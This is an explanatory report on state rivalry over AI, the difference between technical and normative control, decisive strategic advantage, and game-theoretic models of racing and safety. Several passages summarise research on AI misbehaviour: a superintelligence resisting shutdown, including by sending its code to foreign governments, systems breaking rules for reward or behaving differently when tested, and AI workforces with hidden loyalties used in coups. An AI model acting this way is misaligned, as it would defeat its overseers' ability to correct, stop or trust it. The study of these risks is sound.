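# Competition between states for AI dominance and the loss of normative control over superintelligence

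## What states compete for, and what normative control means

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring military and economic power. The competition is mainly between the United States and China. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. In the United States, at least, private companies do most of the development. American firms and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

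Many researchers fear that this rivalry will lead states to use very capable AI in armies, intelligence services and police forces before law, ethics and public accountability can govern it. They worry most about AI far more capable than people, because a mistake with such a system might be impossible to undo.

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A single system that could replace a foreign ministry's lawyers, analysts and programmers would qualify. Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts since then have put the date much earlier.

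Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess is not superintelligent, but one that could also design weapons better than the best engineers and negotiate better than the best diplomats would be. No state has shown that it has such a system. According to Segal, many leaders of the top AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

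A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. In an online discussion, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader offered the example of the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs and could have struck Soviet cities while it built more. Another reader objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the loss of a few more cities would not have defeated it. The objection is a good one, and it gives some sense of how large the lead must be. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

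In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state might train AI to find enemy submarines to protect its own cities. Its rival, now less sure that it could retaliate after a nuclear strike, might build more missiles or a similar AI. This can start a race even if neither government wants domination and both would rather go slowly, because each speeds up development or deployment in the expectation that the other will.

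### Technical control and normative control

Most writing about "losing control" of AI leaves open who would lose it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long treatments of the subject do not first establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the system's parts must also fit those of the whole. Control in this sense is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control in the same situation where another has lost it.

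When a state uses AI, at least two groups matter, the operators and everyone they are supposed to answer to. Technical control is the operators' ability to make an AI system do what they intend and to stop it. Normative control is the ability of people and institutions to set the system's purposes and limits through law, ethics and public accountability, to check that operators keep to them, and to enforce them.

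Suppose a parliament authorises its navy to use an AI system to track foreign warships, and a commander secretly uses it against opposition politicians at home. Technical control is complete, because the system follows every order exactly and halts when the commander tells it to. An engineer who inspected the software would find no fault in it. But the parliament has lost control in just the way Chin and colleagues describe. It set a goal but cannot see what the navy is doing, so it has no occasion to decide anything or intervene.

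Better technical control can even make normative control harder to keep. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an extreme example in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined a dictator whose robotic soldiers and police are "perfectly obedient" and so never join a coup or popular rebellion. Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse an order, and such machines would end that dependence. Aschenbrenner used this to argue that the United States should reach superintelligence before China. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States too. This follows from Aschenbrenner's own example, because perfectly obedient machines would be dangerous whichever country owned them.

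Loss of control, in which no human can correct or stop an AI system, removes both technical and normative control. A court may order a ministry to shut the system down, and the order binds the ministry, but the ministry has no means of obeying it. Technical control is therefore necessary for normative control, but not sufficient. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to think a superintelligence might end up beyond correction. It could achieve almost none of its aims, whatever they were, once switched off, so it would have an incentive to prevent that. How likely this is remains controversial.

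Much of the strategic debate concerns only technical control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that its operators will be able to control the system. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" agree about the speed and power of the technology but expect humanity to lose control of it. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order between states. Even if the first camp is right that the operators can control the system, the question of who would control the operators remains open.

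The definition of normative control names ethics and accountability alongside law because laws differ between countries, and where a ruler writes the law alone, a use of AI can be lawful and still escape any public accountability. Private suppliers also make the term harder to apply. A company that forbids certain uses of its model limits what a government can do, but voters did not choose the company. Segal considers it unresolved whether firms or the state should govern AI, and cites a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as evidence.

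Normative control can fail with existing AI systems. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

### The feared chain of events

The fear that rivalry between states will cost the public its hold over AI has four links:

1. Leaders believe that a lead in AI brings dominance, or that a rival's lead would bring defeat.
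2. They deploy AI sooner than they otherwise would.
3. To do so they weaken something that takes time or stands in the way: testing, legal review, human judgement over particular decisions, or the limits that suppliers set on use.
4. Harm follows, through error, misuse or loss of control.

The first link requires only that leaders believe superintelligence would bring dominance, and they may be wrong. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. *A Race to Extinction*, in the *Harvard International Review*, recounts that the "missile gap" was a myth and the United States was ahead, but the fear had already driven a build-up. Speeches, official plans and budgets are evidence of what leaders believe. Strategic argument about whether superintelligence would bring dominance is evidence of whether they are right, which matters mainly because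 somebody might correct a mistaken belief.

Game models address the second and third links. In *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), teams that all want to build the first powerful AI have an incentive to skimp on safety. Such models show what follows from their assumptions, but finding out whether governments behave that way requires evidence from the history of earlier arms races, military rules and contracts. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which a race could do the damage. It leaves less time to work out how to make AI pursue the aims its designers intend, draws money and researchers away from that problem, and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. It also encourages secrecy, which weakens normative control directly because the public cannot debate a programme it has not heard of. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan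 Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who dread falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

Experiments, war games and the record of AI in actual wars provide evidence about error and misuse in the fourth link. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI's dangers, adds a reason to expect both: as fighting becomes faster than human decisions, people find it harder to keep meaningful control over it. No superintelligence has escaped control, so there is no such case to study.

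The chain can break at any point, so evidence for one link is not evidence for the whole. A government may believe in the value of a lead and still not hurry, or it may hurry but keep its lawyers involved. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. The links can also reinforce each other across borders, since one state's early deployment gives its rival a reason to believe it is falling behind.

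This evidence comes from a world without superintelligence, and some of it carries over better than the rest. The first three links depend mostly on people, such as ministers, generals, procurement officers and judges. The same sorts of people would decide whether to deploy a superintelligence, probably under greater pressure, so how they have treated safety rules is a fair if rough guide. The fourth link depends much more on what the system can do. Rendall and colleagues point to current AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and to systems that can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Applying this evidence to superintelligence requires assuming that such traits persist or grow as AI becomes more capable. They might, but they might also shrink with better training. More capable AI could also help states monitor arms control agreements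 or avoid misjudging each other in a crisis.

The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help estimate how large the danger is.

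### How the idea developed

People worried about controlling superintelligence before they worried about states competing to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) traces the worry about control to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, summarises the argument he added about competition, which is that if several projects are close to building powerful AI and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which amounts to a demand for normative control: people should develop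 superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In the same guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that the race model was probably too simple to fit reality. For instance, customers might reward careful firms, and safety and capability might support each other in some kinds of AI.

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan that calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aims to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 and promises "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, though he also called a monopoly strongly undesirable (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). In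 the United States the argument turned to superintelligence in 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or more could be militarily decisive, and a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicted that the contest would intensify, and by 2026 President Trump was saying that whoever wins AI, wins. Opponents of racing have also become more vocal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a shared moratorium on superintelligence if they come to see loss of control as harmful enough. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it already has.

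## Would the first state with superintelligence dominate the others?

The race is driven by the belief that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing often treat as one. The claims are that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and that racing is still the best policy once rivals respond. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that racing is foolish.

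### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

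He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of technology, about the gap between the Iraqi army and the forces that destroyed it. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any particular wonder weapon.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that a long lead is the best hope for safety. A government two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months to check that it could trust its AI, but one only two months ahead could not. He expects treaties to fail because, if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that cheated could win outright. During the Cold War, a state that cheated by building a few more warheads gained little, because each side already had thousands. He wants the United States and its allies to pull well ahead and then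 offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

### Faster research and cyber attack

This case depends entirely on the process I. J. Good described, in which AI designs better AI. A laboratory could run vast numbers of copies of any system that matched its best researchers, and progress might then keep accelerating in what people now call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, since AI agents now do so much of the programming in AI development. In the 2023 survey of experts, more than half of the respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

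Mateusz points out that nobody knows what would set off such a process or where it would stop. Current models still lack some of the skills it would need. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. These weaknesses may not last. The same newsletter reports that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game at all to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic level.

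The leader could use its research advantage for hacking before it had built any new weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hackers shutting down the armed forces of any state without superintelligence. James Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND volume, replies that states already keep their nuclear systems largely cut off from outside networks and could isolate them much more rigorously. He adds that the damage from hacking is usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. He is less confident about conventional forces. A state that could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its opponent's communications might gain a great deal in the short run, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

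### Nuclear deterrents

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominance, because a state that can destroy its attacker's cities doesn't need to win on the battlefield. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons before their owner could fire them, or intercept them in flight. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do both. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected to sabotage nuclear forces.

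Fearon answers that such a strike would have to succeed against submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse in realistic conditions. For example, if a state has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves the attacker roughly a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would also have to trust the 99.9 percent figure without a realistic test.

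The defender can use decoys to make the problem even harder. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

On missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent. That is an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if the warheads had been nuclear, the remaining 1 percent would have meant three nuclear explosions. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this problem by building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon thinks that attackers would still have the easier job, since they can use decoys and missiles that change course at random. They could also attack without missiles.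 Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences, and a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon's argument is more convincing than his opponents' as long as engineers can reason about the AI, but it has gaps. Countermeasures take time, which a rival that was falling behind quickly might not have. Some are also very dangerous. States might preserve deterrence by hiding nuclear bombs in each other's ports, but this would make accidents and misunderstandings much more likely. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a country's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues cite research by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) which found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans.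 This is far from mind control, but it is relevant to the weakest part of Fearon's case.

Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Fearon compares arguments that appeal to this possibility to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, no policy could protect against it and there is little left to discuss. He suggests starting with what it could not do. For instance, no computer could predict where a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that such reasoning helps, and compare people who speculate about superintelligent weapons to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But if our guesses are so unreliable, so is the confident prediction that superintelligence would disarm a nuclear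 power, and a government has little basis for risking everything on that prediction.

### Economic growth and conquest

A state could also gain dominance more slowly, through economic growth. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade, while one that grows by 3 percent is about a third larger. The leading state could then build more drones, interceptors and ships than everyone else.

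The first state with superintelligence could dominate the others only as fast as its factories and ministries allowed. Even a very good design for a drone swarm requires production lines, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. For this reason, Fearon suspects that the main military benefit of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends largely on how well the country is governed.

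Fearon also doubts that wealth would enable a state to conquer others. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon likens war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A side with a smaller army can outbid its opponent if it cares more about the outcome.

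This protects only states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them, and most countries have none of their own. Fearon accepts that an early lead in military AI could help a state seize territory at the margins. For example, it might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead could therefore matter a great deal even if it is not decisive.

Even overwhelming superiority may not give a state control over others. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz concedes that the island is weaker evidence than the wars, since nobody has much to gain by subduing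 it. The lead a state would need also depends on what it is willing to do. The question in the post is whether a state could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm, and a government willing to kill millions of people would need a smaller lead.

### How large the leads are now

The best available measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so the comparison roughly shows how far apart the two countries are in AI.

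Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

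The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for military purposes. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

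A state that is behind in AI can still do a lot of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

These leads are much shorter than the one in Aschenbrenner's argument. At ten times the normal rate of progress, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of normal technological progress. For that lead to match the gap in the Gulf War, progress would have to be roughly 80 to 120 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but the argument then depends on extreme speed, and the historical example no longer supports it.

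The real American lead may be longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company would also not have to release a system that was improving itself. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, so it could run several times as many copies of an equally good model.

Theft would shorten the lead again. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, some of which a person could explain in a one-hour call. Stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher would help China even more, because it could use them to start its own intelligence explosion. He rightly offers this as a reason to lock down the laboratories, but it is also a reason to doubt that a decisive lead would last long enough to use.

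### How a disputed advantage could cause war

Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, leaders who believe otherwise may still go to war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will soon be able to disarm it, and considers that ten times as bad as the consequences of bombing the rival's data centres now. By its own reckoning, the government should bomb them, even if the true chance is zero. The rival, expecting this, has a reason to strike first.

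AI makes it easier for states to misjudge each other's strength, because outsiders cannot count it as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might secretly have penetrated the other's systems, so that both enter a war expecting to win. Fearon thinks the possibility of secret penetration could also restrain states, because a general who fears that hackers are inside his own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation. Taiwan increases the danger of war, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

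Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive war may not happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber attacks may not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either government might take a similar risk if it saw the other's AI improving explosively. Some strategists even propose using a standing threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

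This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires China to watch the American lead grow until it has to accept a deal. He acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". Sarah Kreps, also in the RAND volume, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. But racing tends to make governments more secretive, so they are unlikely to get both speed and openness.

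Mateusz adds that a race could leave both countries worse off if neither gains a decisive advantage. They would have far more destructive weapons and trust each other less than when they began.

### Who would hold the advantage

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: war, being overtaken, and losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and if the American government persuades everyone that the winner will rule the world, it has no guarantee that the winner will be the United States. Loss of control is a danger that earlier arms races did not have. The AI itself could end up dominating every state, including the one that built it.

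Competition between states could help a superintelligence escape human control. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence trying to avoid being switched off could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that believed superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage might well accept. Doubts about national dominance are little reassurance, because Mateusz observes that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation even if no country could reliably use it to gain power over others.

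Aschenbrenner answers that the leader can "cash in" part of its lead to make the AI safe. But his example of a pause lasts six months, twice the gap Raschka measured between public models. He also says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The leader must also want to pause. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims.

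Even if the operators keep control, particular people would directly hold the advantage, rather than "the United States" or "China". The forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders the agency to hand over the system, the agency can refuse. The post argues that the result would be much the same whichever country built the superintelligence.

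Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), treat the control of superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutionalism, the tradition of dividing power so that nobody holds all of it. Rendall and colleagues quote their remark that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), give a more specific account, which Fearon summarises. The head of an AI project, a head of state or a military officer could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. The workforce might control armies of robots and drones, and its loyalty might be hard to detect. Inspectors could then approve a system that seemed to obey the law and find out only during the coup that it did not.

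Staging a coup would probably require much less capable AI than dominating the world. Hidden submarines and isolated computer networks protect a country against foreigners, but not against its own president, who already commands the submarines. Fearon, who is sceptical about decisive advantage, remarks that if AI did have godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

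One reply is that the DARPA story assumes a machine that can beat an army from the start. A weaker system would need soldiers, engineers and power-station staff until robots replaced them, and any of these people could refuse to help. Another reply is that the plotters would have competitors. If other agencies and companies had AI only three months behind, a president or a court could use it to resist, provided they also had enough chips to run it.

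Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could produce a despotic state, but could also weaken the state's legitimacy compared with private groups that have their own AGI. Segal warns that AI companies with superintelligence could use cyber attacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Keeping the technology away from the government would therefore not be enough to prevent a seizure of power.

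An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), argues that a democracy should spread AI among many hands, because an authoritarian rival cannot do the same without losing control. It claims the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation. The essay accepts that some concentration is unavoidable, because nobody should give unverified strangers AI that can help make a pathogen. Spreading the most powerful system among more laboratories or agencies makes it harder for one faction to monopolise it and stage a coup, but gives foreign spies more places to steal it from.

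## Game models of racing and safety

Leaders may be wrong to think that superintelligence would bring dominance, but the belief could still lead them to cut corners on safety. Game theory is one way to work out when it would. A modeller lists the choices open to each state, assigns a number to how much each state values each outcome, and looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no state could gain by changing its own choice alone. The numbers are invented, so these models can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They are useful because people who disagree about racing often start from different unstated assumptions, and building a model requires stating them.

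### Trading safety for speed

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the precipice*, in which Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions slow a team down, but they protect everybody if that team wins.

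A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility ("enmity" in the paper). If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D (Δ in the paper). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore overtakes if

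s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The most safety the leader can keep without losing the race is s = D/e, where D is its lead and e is the level of hostility, or total safety if D is larger than e. With a lead of 0.1 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. At that level, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.1 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4 instead of the 0.25 it would get by losing.

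Both teams would prefer a careful leader to this outcome, but competition still keeps the leader from being careful. Doubling the lead (D) to 0.2 or halving the hostility (e) to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety to 0.4. Aschenbrenner's case for a long American lead is a case for raising D, while diplomacy aims to lower e. If the effort to double the lead also doubles the hostility, the leader's safety does not change.

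Armstrong and colleagues then let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. As µ approaches zero, everything depends on cutting corners, and the teams abandon safety altogether. The results also depend on what the teams know. With two teams, maximum hostility and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

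- zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own
- 42 percent if every team knows every capability.

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so a risky winner requires both teams to be weak. When everything is public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong they both are. This happens more often, which makes public information more dangerous, but the order can reverse when hostility is low. With e and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capabilities and 67 percent if they know everything.

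In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is much less true now. Anyone can compare models within days of their release, although companies can still hide unreleased ones.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. Going from two teams to five, with the same hostility and µ = 2, raises it from 42 to 67 percent when capabilities are public, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk by making a weak and reckless winner less likely. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that persuading teams to merge would usually be the most useful step.

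### Luck and frustrated laggards

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If one state's score is higher by k, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety becomes D/e again.

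States have little reason to sacrifice safety when the result is mostly luck, so low decisiveness generally makes a race safer. It also weakens the warning about public knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, the larger effect is that states compete less hard when they discover they are far apart.

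Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily on the project. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain the change just as well.

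A race is likely to be decisive if the next technology is an improved version of an existing one, and indecisive if it requires a new idea. If the heads of AI companies are right that models keep improving predictably with size, the race to superintelligence is probably decisive, which is the more dangerous kind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. A state's own precautions then protect it less, because its rival's carelessness can harm it even when it wins, so both states take fewer precautions. This is a serious problem for superintelligence, because a government that came second might well finish its own system anyway.

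Timing also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn about a technology as they race. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology without any risk, but its rival may deploy first.

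Safety research can backfire in this model. In an example with fairly low hostility and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version of the technology if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither does. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using versions they had considered too dangerous. Once states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial improvement until they can make the technology much safer.

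In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is somewhat behind may gamble on a version it barely understands, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a capable laggard, provided hostility is high. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating, whereas a runner even further back gives up.

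A lead over China that is too short to make it give up could be worse than no lead at all, which complicates the plan of staying ahead. The models' results are much more consistent on hostility, which does not make a race safer in any of them.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Promises to hold back would fail, because each side would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race. Promises can then hold if each side believes the other.

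*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues always loses security on this measure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that destroys both countries. The paper justifies this omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. Some governments may think this way, but the model then assumes the conclusion it is meant to establish.

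*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the size of a possible catastrophe determines which game the states are playing. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that proceeds at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of disaster.

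If both go at the normal pace, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.1. The left-hand side is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. If c is 2, a country gets 6 when both are restrained and 7.2 when it alone accelerates, so it accelerates. Its rival does the same, and both get 4. If c is 4, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5.2, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because both countries lose c as soon as either accelerates. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still loses c and also falls behind.

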